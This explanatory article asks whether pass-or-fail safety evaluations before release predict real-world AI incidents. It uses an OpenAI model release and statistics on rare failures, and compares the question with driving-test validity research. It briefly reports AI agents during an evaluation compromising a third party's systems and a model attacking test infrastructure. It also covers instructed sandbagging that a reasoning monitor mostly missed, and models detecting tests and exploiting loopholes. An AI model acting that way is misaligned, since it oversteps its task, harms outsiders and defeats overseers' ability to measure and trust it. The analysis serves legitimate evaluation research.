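# Do pass or fail evaluations before release predict real-world AI incidents?

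## Defining the gate, the incident and the prediction

A deployment gate is a rule that a developer may release an AI system only if it reaches a set result on specified tests. The result that separates a pass from a fail is the pass mark, or threshold. Such gates are much older than AI. Learners take a driving test before driving alone, doctors sit board exams, and airline pilots fly checks in a simulator. The usual argument for these gates is that a short test predicts how a long and risky job will go.

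In AI, the gate began as company policy. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Anthropic's first version defined levels of dangerous capability and committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), such frameworks later served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, though most such efforts remain voluntary. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses capability levels, while Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now emphasizes risk reports and outside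 review of them.

Developers use two kinds of test in a gate. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, including dangerous things someone could use it for. A safety evaluation measures how a model tends to behave, such as how often it gives harmful or deceptive answers. A high score is a good sign on a safety evaluation but a warning on a test of dangerous capability.

### One gate, from first test to release

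OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and readers can follow the whole release decision in the company's documents. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the rules and tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was already revising those rules before the release. The levels that matter are High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats, and Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one or can carry out the whole engineering cycle without a person.

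For the High level OpenAI ran four tests of laboratory skill. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, gives these results:

| Test | Task | Threshold | Astra's score | Score counting refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 questions; mark every true statement and no false one | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 questions on repairing faulty published lab protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
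| Tacit knowledge | 60 multiple-choice questions on hands-on know-how | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 questions on errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The last column counts refusals as successes because OpenAI trains its models to decline many such questions, and a model may refuse questions it could answer. On the tacit-knowledge test, whether Astra crosses the threshold depends on which column is used. In the last column, Astra crossed three of the four thresholds. OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution, but noted that two of those three tests may have become too easy to be informative. Astra stayed below the threshold on all four additional tests for the Critical level.

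Cybersecurity was harder to assess. A model counts as Critical in this category if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra met this threshold, and it paused the internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls. In later tests, Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine V8, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the material in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different historical flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built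 a second set from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended.

OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser, supervising for safety but offering no ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a build that lacked some production protections, and 12 hours later it had one against the official release. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in its main suite, but recorded no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The evidence was mixed, so deciding whether Astra met the Critical threshold required judgment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, concluded that it did.

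That finding raised the standard of protection required for release but did not block it. Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's Safety Advisory Group receives a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report, assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation to the leadership. Astra's safeguards included live monitoring that can halt a task and training against misuse. In a set of cyber jailbreak tests, the model refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The leadership judged the safeguards sufficient. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that a limited set of organisations would get the model first, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers to follow within days. This order resembles a staged release, in which a developer widens access or autonomy in steps that each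 depend on the record so far, although a few days provide little evidence for deciding the next step.

So a pass at this gate combines two judgements. Astra passed because OpenAI concluded that it had a dangerous ability and that the protections around that ability were good enough. OpenAI used test scores in making both judgements, but the scores alone didn't determine either.

### What counts as an incident

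An incident is an event after release in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Some events are hard to classify. In 2026, AI agents running one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This harmed a third party, but the agents were working on a test rather than for customers, so a strict reading of the definition excludes it. A gate at release would also have come too late to prevent it, which is one reason OpenAI now requires alignment tests before its own staff may use such a model.

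A misbehaviour rate is the share of a model's real responses that a fixed grading procedure marks as undesired, whether or not harm followed. OpenAI produced something close to one when it simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks and found that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Misbehaviour is far more common than harm, so it is much easier to count.

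A model's failure rate on a test can be a poor proxy for the incidents it causes. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and warned against treating the two as equivalent, since halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm it does. They found that 79% of the benchmarks reduce safety to a pass or fail rate, and that only 36 of the 210 distinguish more severe harms from milder ones. The number of incidents also depends on how often users ask the questions a model gets wrong. Suppose two chatbots each mishandle one in a hundred questions about drug doses. If such questions make up a tenth of the traffic on one and a thousandth on the other, the first will give a hundred times as many bad answers for the same volume of use, even though their test scores are identical.

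OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own figures. It builds its main safety benchmark from conversations that earlier models handled badly, and it tests the model without the filters used in the finished product. Error rates on that benchmark therefore do not represent ordinary use. They are useful for comparing one model with the next, but estimating how many people will be harmed requires other data.

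### What it means for a test to predict

Predictive validity is how well a test result forecasts a later outcome that matters. Psychologists, who developed the idea for exams and hiring tests, call that outcome the criterion. For a deployment gate, the natural criterion is incidents.

Content validity is how well a test covers the job, and it is separate from predictive validity. An examiner can judge it before anyone has passed by comparing the questions with a description of the work, whereas judging predictive validity requires tracking how people do after the test. A driving test that includes motorways, night driving and heavy rain covers the job well, but only crash records can show whether people with better marks crash less. A written quiz on traffic law covers very little of driving, but it might still pick out careful people.

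Most of the case for current AI tests is about their content, meaning whether they cover the relevant skills. OpenAI chose its four laboratory tests because it hypothesised that hands-on skill is a main bottleneck for a novice trying to make a biological weapon. It took the thresholds from human performance. The 31% threshold on the virology test, for example, is roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile in a sample of 36. For a test of how well a model predicts which bat coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells, OpenAI set the threshold after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledged that this was difficult. These are reasonable ways to begin when the feared event has never happened, but they are still judgements about coverage, and nobody has yet compared the scores with a record of later harm.

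People who ask whether a gate "works" may also have any of three questions in mind:

- Do better scores mean fewer incidents among those who passed?
- Would those who failed have done worse, had someone let them through?
- Does having the gate at all lower incidents, for instance by making candidates prepare?

An invented case shows how much the answers can differ. A hundred firms each sell an AI assistant that books appointments for clinics, and all the assistants are equally busy. In a year without any exam, 30 of the hundred products have a serious incident. That 30% is the base rate, meaning how common the outcome is in the whole group before any test result is known. The regulator then announces an exam, and every firm spends months repairing its product. Eighty pass and twenty fail, but as an experiment the regulator allows all hundred on to the market, and nothing else changes. Over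 the next year, incidents occur in 4 of the 40 products with the highest scores, 4 of the 40 that passed with lower scores, and 2 of the 20 that failed, a rate of 10% in each group. The exam cut incidents by two thirds because every firm prepared for it, even though neither the scores among passing products nor the pass or fail results predicted which products would have an incident.

If 6 of the 20 failed products had an incident instead of 2, their relative risk, which is the risk in one group divided by the risk in another, would be 30% over 10%, or 3. The exam would then separate bad products from acceptable ones, although a high pass would still be no safer than a narrow one. Another measure of the exam's strength is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a test result is if the system is unsafe than if it is safe. Of the 14 products that had an incident, 6 would have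 failed the exam (43%), compared with 14 of the 86 that had none (16%). A fail would therefore be about 2.6 times as probable for a product that later had an incident. Even an exam that sorts this well might not reduce the total number of incidents if the clinics that lose their assistant switch to an unexamined chatbot that has incidents just as often.

Each question needs its own evidence. Anyone can study the products on the market, but a sample that includes only products that passed tends to show a weaker correlation than a sample of all evaluated products would, an effect known as range restriction. To learn about the products that failed, someone has to release a few of them or find some that were released anyway. Measuring the effect of the gate as a whole requires a comparison with a time or place that had no gate.

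Unlike a driving test, a gate like OpenAI's requires stronger safeguards for models that cross a danger threshold than for those that don't. If the safeguards work, the most dangerous models may have the fewest incidents. Researchers who ignored the safeguards would then conclude that the capability test doesn't predict incidents, or even that crossing the threshold predicts fewer of them.

### Why people expect a pass to mean something, and why others doubt it

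*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes two premises that developers often rely on when they claim a tested model is safe. The first is that a model that doesn't show a capability under test probably can't use it to do harm. The second is that testers will see milder forms of a dangerous capability before the dangerous form appears. Both have some basis in common sense. Testers can also run a model through thousands of trials and build new tests from past failures. For example, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI turned the hardest tasks from that evaluation into traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to in 56% of runs, and Astra tried to in none. A difference that large probably has some bearing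 on behaviour after release.

Test results also change what companies do. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A gate can be useful in this way even if its scores predict incidents poorly.

Barnett and Thiergart themselves think the two premises are weak. A test can prove that a model has an ability, but failing to find one is little evidence that the model lacks it, because a better method might have drawn it out. In their example from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a class of memory flaws on one benchmark. With better tools, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could retry. OpenAI concedes the general point and describes its evaluations of Astra as a lower bound on what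 the model can do. Forerunners may also appear at the same time as the danger they are supposed to precede.

A model might also do badly on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the sabotaged answers. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment is evidence that it can do this, not that it is inclined to. Evaluations can also miss harms that nobody thought to test for. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 cover risks known and defined in advance, and 2 look for wholly unforeseen ones.

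These objections mainly weaken the claim that a pass proves a model is safe. Predicting incidents requires less evidence than proving safety. An insurer only needs to show that some drivers crash more than others, not that a driver cannot crash. Similarly, an evaluation that misses part of a model's ability could still rank models usefully by risk.

The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. Bengio and colleagues add that the gap has grown because models now more often distinguish tests from real use (evaluation awareness) and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed until after release. The report draws on more than a hundred experts and on nominees from over 30 countries, so its view is close to a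 consensus. But "not reliably" could describe anything from a test with no predictive value to one that is right most of the time, and a regulator would treat those two very differently.

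## Calculating what a pass can tell you

If a regulator knows how common accidents are and how much riskier the people who fail a test are than those who pass, they can work out how many accidents the test will prevent. Suppose 1,000 people take a driving test, all of them drive for a year whether they pass or fail, and 100 have an accident. The test fails 200 people, whose risk of an accident is 1.25 times that of those who pass. Horswill, Hill and Wetton found this ratio among new drivers in Queensland in *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash involvement?*

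Call the risk among those who passed p. The 800 who passed have 800p accidents between them, and the 200 who failed have 200 × 1.25p, or 250p. The total of 1,050p must equal 100, so p is about 9.5%, and the risk among those who failed is about 11.9%. With the counts rounded, the results look like this:

| | Accident | No accident | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 24 | 176 | 200 | 11.9% |
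| Passed | 76 | 724 | 800 | 9.5% |
| Everyone | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10.0% |

If the examiner keeps the 200 off the road, that prevents about 24 of the 100 accidents. Turning away 200 people at random would have prevented 20. The test's accuracy in identifying riskier drivers therefore accounts for only about four of the prevented accidents, and the rest are prevented because there are fewer drivers. Of the 200 people turned away, 176 would have driven all year without an accident.

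A pass also barely changes the estimated risk for any one candidate, lowering it from 10% to 9.5%. The test fails 24% of the people who will have an accident and 20% of those who won't, so the likelihood ratio of a fail is only about 1.2.

As long as the relative risk stays at 1.25, changing the base rate doesn't alter the 24%, but it does change how many people the examiner turns away for each accident prevented. That number is about 8 at a base rate of 10%, 84 at 1%, and 8,400 at 1 in 10,000. A regulator might accept turning away 8,400 people to prevent a catastrophe, but would be unlikely to accept it to prevent a dented bumper.

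The pass mark matters too, because it sets how many candidates fail. If a share f of candidates fails, and their relative risk is R, then rejecting them removes fR/(1 − f + fR) of the accidents:

| Share who fail | Accidents removed if R = 1.25 | If R = 3 | If R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 14% | 34% |
| 20% | 24% | 43% | 71% |
| 50% | 56% | 75% | 91% |

If the relative risk is 1.25, the examiner must reject almost half the candidates to remove half the accidents. R is fixed within each column of the table, but in practice it changes with the pass mark, because a stricter examiner also fails people who are close to average.

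### Correcting for the candidates nobody could follow

Behind a working gate, only the people who passed have driving records. Their scores lie close together, so range restriction makes the test look weaker than it is. Psychologists usually correct for this with a formula that Karl Pearson published in 1903 and Robert Thorndike made widely known in 1949:

r' = rU / √(1 − r² + r²U²)

Here r is the correlation among those who passed, and r' is the estimate for all candidates. U is the spread (standard deviation) of scores among all candidates divided by the spread among those who passed. If r is 0.20 and U is 1.5, the numerator is 0.30 and the denominator is √1.05, so r' is about 0.29.

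We can derive the formula by scaling the scores and outcomes so that each has a standard deviation of 1 among those who passed. The score then accounts for r² of the variance in outcomes, and the remaining 1 − r² is scatter. Among all candidates, the standard deviation of the scores is U times as large. If the outcome changes with the score at the same rate in this larger group, the score contributes r²U² to the variance. If the scatter is also the same, the total variance is 1 − r² + r²U². The corrected correlation is the square root of the score's share of that total.

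Both conditions are assumptions, as Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017) explain in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*. The relationship must be a straight line that continues below the pass mark, and the scatter around it must be equal at every score. Nobody can confirm either from the passing candidates alone. For instance, if learners with very low marks can't read road signs, their risk might jump below the pass mark, where there are no records.

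Learner drivers in Sweden normally have to pass a theory test before they may take the practical one, but for six months in 2006 the road authority let some of them take the practical test whatever their theory score. This gave researchers a rare chance to check Thorndike's formula against actual results. Wiberg and Sundström (2009), in *A comparison of two approaches to correction of restriction of range*, analysed the results of 2,254 learners, of whom 1,535 had passed the theory test. Among those who passed, theory scores correlated −0.12 with the number of faults in the practical test. Thorndike's formula corrected this to −0.24, and the actual correlation for all the learners was −0.28. The formula recovered most of the correlation lost by looking only at those who passed, although the outcome was another test and not a crash record.

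The simple formula does less well when examiners select on more than one criterion. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated 1,000 applicants to a course, whose entrance test scores correlated 0.60 with later success, and admitted the top fifth on the sum of test score and school grades. Applicants with poor test scores could then get in only with very good grades, which weakened the link between test score and success among those admitted. Over 1,000 repetitions, the simple formula underestimated the correlation by 0.10 on average, while a version that also uses the combined score was almost exactly right. OpenAI's decision on Astra also used more than one criterion.

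When the outcome is yes-or-no, such as whether a driver had an accident, its correlation with a test score also depends on the base rate among all candidates, which a researcher who can follow only the passing candidates doesn't know. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, treat the unseen outcomes as missing data. They fit a model to the selected candidates, use it to fill in plausible outcomes for the rejected ones, repeat this 20 times and average the results. In their simulations, this method was usually more accurate than Thorndike's formula, and it also estimated the base rate. When only a tenth of candidates were selected, both methods still underestimated the test's correlation with the outcome.

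### How luck hides a good test

Even with records for everyone, accidents are a noisy measure of how safely a person drives, because a careless driver can go years without a crash. De Winter, Dodou and Stanton (2015), in *A quarter of a century of the DBQ*, simulated five million drivers with different underlying liabilities to accidents and correlated each driver's liability with their number of accidents. The correlation was 0.58 at an average of 0.5 accidents per driver, which is typical of three years of self-reports, and 0.37 at an average of 0.16, which is typical of three years of official records. No test could be expected to beat those figures, because the simulation used the drivers' true liability as the predictor.

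The ceiling is √(m/(m + 1)), where m is the average number of accidents per driver. In the distribution that de Winter and colleagues assumed, differences in liability contribute m² to the variance of the accident counts, and chance contributes m. As accidents become rarer, m² shrinks much faster than m, so chance accounts for a growing share of the variance.

A test that correlates 0.29 with true liability would correlate about 0.11 (0.29 × 0.37) with three years of official records. If only one driver in a hundred had an accident, the ceiling would fall from 0.37 to 0.10 and the test's correlation to 0.03, and a researcher could easily dismiss the test as useless.

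A valuable test can have only a tiny correlation with a rare event. In the simulated population, an examiner who could see everyone's true accident liability and failed the worst fifth would remove 52% of accidents, however rare accidents were. Longer records make differences in liability easier to detect. When de Winter and colleagues combined four rounds of answers from 975 real drivers, the correlation between the violations they admitted and the accidents they reported rose from 0.14 to 0.24.

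### What a clean run leaves open

The worst AI harms may be so rare that testers never see one. A developer might run 3,000 independent trials and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability that all n trials go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean run is the p that makes this probability 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, or 0.1% for 3,000 trials.

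By the rule of three, 3,000 trials without a failure put the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate at about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a billion uses would produce a million failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) notes that people send language models billions of queries every day. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer would need three million clean trials, and there could still be a thousand failures in a billion uses.

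The 95% in this rule means that a model failing once in 1,000 uses would have shown at least one failure in 95% of such test runs. It doesn't mean that the model probably fails that often, and the true rate may well be zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the lower end of the standard exact confidence interval stays at zero until testers see a harmful output, which can take a very large number of samples when harm is rare.

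### Kaur's bound on the evidence in a clean result

An upper limit on the failure rate doesn't tell a regulator how far to change their mind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures this with a likelihood ratio. Red-team evaluations are tests in which people or programs play the attacker and try to make a model misbehave. Kaur compares two possible models, one that gives harmful answers at a rate p and a safer one that does so half as often. The likelihood ratio of a clean run on n prompts is the chance of a clean run from the worse model divided by the chance from the better one:

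[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

A ratio of 1 means the run provides no evidence, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence that the model is the safer one. Kaur calculates the ratio for 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. When p is 1%, the ratio is about 0.07, so a regulator who began at even odds would then put the chance of having the worse model at 7%. When p is 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77, and the regulator would still put that chance at 44%.

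| Harm rate of the worse model | Chance that it gives a clean run on 520 prompts | Likelihood ratio | Clean prompts needed for a ratio of 0.1 | Clean prompts needed for a ratio of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 0.77 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 0.97 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 0.997 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Kaur concludes from the top row that safety benchmarks are useful for common harms, and she thinks critics who sometimes treat them as close to worthless overcorrect. If a harm is common enough that a bad model should produce it several times in a test, its absence is informative, and a few hundred prompts are enough for such a test. The same benchmark provides almost no information about rare harms. If 100,000 prompts is the practical limit, a run with no failures reduces the odds that the model is the worse one by less than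 half for harm rates below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur thinks developers should stop building larger benchmarks for such harms and look for other kinds of evidence.

The weak result at 0.1% doesn't depend on the choice to compare with a model half as harmful. If the comparison were with a model that never did harm, the ratio for 520 clean prompts would still be 0.59, because a model with a 0.1% harm rate passes all 520 prompts 59% of the time.

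The strength of evidence needed depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model would be a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe, the clean run must bring the ratio down to 0.01. That takes 915 prompts when the harm rate in question is 1% and more than 92,000 when it is 0.01%.

Kaur finds that at a harm rate of 1%, a clean run on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with a single harmful answer. At that rate, however, both results favour the safer model, because the worse model should produce about five harmful answers in 520 prompts. By her formulas, a single harmful answer counts against the model but is weaker evidence than a clean run only when the harm rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. Below that range, the single harmful answer is the stronger evidence.

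Ranking two models takes far more data than ruling out a common harm in one model. A developer would need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between harm rates of 0.5% and 1%. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100.

A skilled attacker can get more evidence from less testing. If an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, its failure against a new model gives a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. Kaur calculates that a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to give the same ratio at a harm rate of 0.1%. But if the campaign also breaks 85% of safe models, its failure gives a ratio of only 0.67. These success rates are invented, and real ones are hard to get. The developer would have to try the campaign on a model known to have the dangerous ability, and on an acceptable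 one, before anyone could interpret a failed attack. If the new model recognises the test and behaves better because of it, the result is weaker evidence than the calculated ratio implies.

### When the trials are not independent

The rule of three and Kaur's table both treat every prompt as an independent trial. But benchmarks often include many variants of one template, and a model that handles one variant will tend to handle the others. In the extreme case, where all the variants of a template succeed or fail together, 3,000 prompts written from 100 templates amount to only 100 trials. A run with no failures then leaves open a failure rate of up to 3%, rather than the 0.1% calculated from 3,000 independent trials.

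Real cases usually fall in between. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ measures how closely results within a template agree (1 means they always match). Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives a rough count of independent trials. With 25 prompts per template and a ρ of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 3,000 prompts then count as about 880 independent trials, and the bound weakens from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 290. Kaur warns that for rare events this is only an approximation.

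Researchers have measured the problem mostly on tests of ability. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that the true margin of error on DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, was three times that given by a calculation that treats the questions as independent. The clustering is more severe in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial maintenance benchmark that generates about 45 questions from each rule. Its design effect is around 40, so its questions are equivalent to about 130 independent ones, too few to tell three leading models apart.

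Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the effect by drawing many samples of 100 school mathematics problems from a larger pool. When the problems came from 100 templates, a model's score varied from sample to sample with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When they came from ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only about half the time. The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, where results from the same code repository were barely correlated. Drawing 40 tasks from only two repositories raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

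So the size of the correction varies widely, and developers need to estimate it for each test. They seldom publish enough for outsiders to estimate it themselves. Kaur reviewed nine safety disclosures from leading developers and found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the disclosures described how much the trials depended on one another.

Testers also tend to ask each question once, although a language model's answers are partly random and may differ each time. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when asked 10,000 times. Lowering the randomness doesn't fully solve this, since *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt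 Sampling* (2026) reports failures even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make a model pick its most likely words. Asking once may still estimate the average failure rate well, but it is a poor guide to what a patient attacker could get by sending the same request thousands of times.

The same team found a way to measure such rare answers with fewer samples. They altered a model's internal activity to make an unsafe copy that gives harmful answers much more often, and collected answers from the copy. They then weighted each answer by how probable it was under the original model compared with the copy, an old method for estimating rare events called importance sampling. They estimated harm rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

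That partly avoids Kaur's limit, which applies to testers who only sample the model and wait. It requires access to the model's internals and an automatic judge that can detect harm. Building a good sampler is also hard. In *PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that generate realistic examples of rare misbehaviour, no earlier training method beat a simple baseline that samples the model until it finds genuine examples and then trains on them.

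### When the prompts do not resemble real use

Every calculation so far gives a failure rate for prompts like those in the test. Suppose that 30 of the 3,000 clean prompts were in languages other than English. Those 30 clean trials are consistent with a failure rate of almost 10% in those languages. If a third of the model's real users write in them, the overall failure rate could be about 3%, or more than 30 million failures in a billion uses. The bound of 1 in 1,000 would hold only for the test's mix of prompts.

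Kaur looked for such a mismatch by comparing two well-known safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real questions from chatbot users. Prompts within the benchmarks had a textual similarity score of about 0.18 with one another, but only about 0.06 with the real questions. The benchmarks' designers wanted prompts that look like attacks, not ordinary conversation, so the low score doesn't make the benchmarks bad tests of malicious use. Checking whether the prompts resemble real attacks would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

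Small differences in wording can matter as much as subject or language. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewrites of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A developer who measures that probability very precisely for one phrasing may therefore learn little about the probability for another.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how bad the worst prompt would be in a batch far larger than the test. They estimated each test prompt's probability of producing the unwanted behaviour and took the ten highest. These ten probabilities fall roughly on a straight line when plotted, on a suitable scale, against how rare such prompts are. The line can then be extended to prompts too rare to appear in the test. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk in 90,000, 86%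 of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

The method used by Jones and colleagues accounts for the size of a deployment, but it assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same source. In their experiments on misuse, a language model wrote both. Developers can get closer to real use with deployment simulation, in which they rerun past users' conversations with the new model. However, people may start to ask for different things once a more capable model is available.

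## Checking the record of driving tests

Licensing agencies keep driving test results and police keep crash records, so researchers can link the two to check whether the results predict later crashes. They have mostly studied road tests and hazard perception tests. In a road test, an examiner sits beside the learner and marks errors. In a hazard perception test, the learner watches traffic scenes on a screen and has to spot developing dangers, usually by pressing a button or clicking on the hazard. Britain and several Australian states require both. Repeated failure on either test is a modest predictor of later crashes, and a single result is a much weaker one.

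### Results among drivers who passed

*Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2022) followed 136,643 people aged 16 to 24 who first took Ohio's road test in 2018. The test has two parts, steering around markers and general driving, and a candidate must collect fewer than 26 error points on each to pass. About 30% failed at the first attempt, but 95% eventually got a licence. The researchers counted the crashes that police recorded for each new driver.

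Each failed attempt before passing was associated with 11% more crashes in the first two months of driving and 8% more over the first year. The score on the test that drivers passed predicted crashes much less well. Each extra error point was associated with about 1% more crashes in the first two months, and over the full year the increase rounds to zero. The standard deviation of those scores was about 8 points, so a driver who passed with 8 more error points than average would be expected to have only about 8% more crashes in the first two months.

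These percentages are adjusted for the driver's age, time on a learner's permit, and the income and education level of the neighbourhood. This is the right adjustment for measuring what the test adds to facts the state already has. It probably understates how well test failures alone would predict crashes, because people from poorer areas failed and crashed more often. Walshe and colleagues also had no data on mileage, so they couldn't separate worse drivers from those who drove more.

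*Attempts at the practical on-road driving test and the hazard perception test* (Boufous, Ivers and colleagues, 2011) found larger differences among Australian drivers who had failed repeatedly. It used data from DRIVE, a study of 20,822 first-year drivers aged 17 to 24 in New South Wales. Drivers who had failed the road test at least four times had 1.79 times the crash risk of those who passed first time. For drivers who had failed the hazard perception test at least twice, the figure was 1.83. The Ohio result is compatible with the road test figure, because an 8% increase in risk per failure compounds to about 1.36 times the risk after four failures, which is within the Australian study's margin of error.

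The two studies may still differ on what a single failure means. In *Literature Review on Hazard Perception Tests*, written for Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand transport agencies, Raftery and Wundersitz (2026) point out that the New South Wales hazard test separated safer from riskier drivers only among those who needed three or more attempts. The Ohio analysis assumes that every failure multiplies the risk by the same amount. Its 8% figure could therefore be an average of almost no increase after one failure and a large increase after several.

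Few people fail that often. The National Academies' *Predicting High-Risk Drivers* (2025), a US review, cites the New South Wales study as finding that 97% of teenagers pass within two attempts. If so, fewer than 3% can have failed four times. Permanently refusing all of them a licence would prevent only about 5% of crashes, according to the earlier formula for the share of accidents a gate removes.

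The clearest result for a road test comes from much older drivers. In 1999, New Zealand began requiring drivers to take a road test every two years from the age of 80. Among all drivers who entered this system in its first three years, each failed test was associated with 33% higher odds of being in an injury crash over the next two years. One plausible reason for the stronger link is that drivers in their eighties differ more in eyesight, attention and physical control, which an examiner can observe. The differences among young drivers are more in how they choose to drive, which is harder to see on a test.

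| Place and age | Comparison | Increase in crash risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 16 to 24 | Each failed road test, first two months | 11% | 4% to 18% |
| Ohio, 16 to 24 | Each failed road test, first year | 8% | 5% to 12% |
| New South Wales, 17 to 24 | Four or more road test failures, against a first-time pass | 79% | 20% to 165% |
| New South Wales, 17 to 24 | Two or more hazard test failures, against a first-time pass | 83% | 27% to 163% |
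| New Zealand, 80 and over | Each failed road test, next two years (odds of an injury crash) | 33% | 14% to 55% |

The intervals for New South Wales are wide, especially for smaller groups. Boufous and colleagues report that drivers from rural and remote areas who failed the hazard test two or more times had 5.5 times the crash risk, with an interval from 1.6 to 18.7. This is good evidence that their risk was higher, but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

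### Following drivers who failed

Everyone in those studies eventually passed. In Queensland, Horswill and colleagues could also follow drivers who had failed. When the state introduced its hazard perception test in 2008, the drivers who took it already held provisional licences and had been driving under restrictions. The researchers could therefore compare crashes between drivers who did badly on the test and those who did well.

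This study is the source of the relative risk of 1.25 in the earlier example of 1,000 drivers. It counts only "active" crashes, in which the driver's car was moving but not parking or reversing, and adjusts for age, sex and how much each person drove. The interval around the 25% increase runs from 6% to 48%. In the example, the people who failed would therefore account for between 21 and 27 of the 100 accidents, compared with 20 if the test had no predictive value.

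Horswill and colleagues defined failing by the cut-off that best separated drivers who crashed from drivers who didn't, rather than by the official pass mark. A cut-off chosen this way usually works better on the drivers used to choose it than on new ones. Raftery and Wundersitz add that the drivers volunteered for the study and reported their own scores and crashes. Errors in those reports would tend to make a real relationship look weaker, while the choice of cut-off would tend to exaggerate it, so it is hard to tell whether the 25% is too high or too low.

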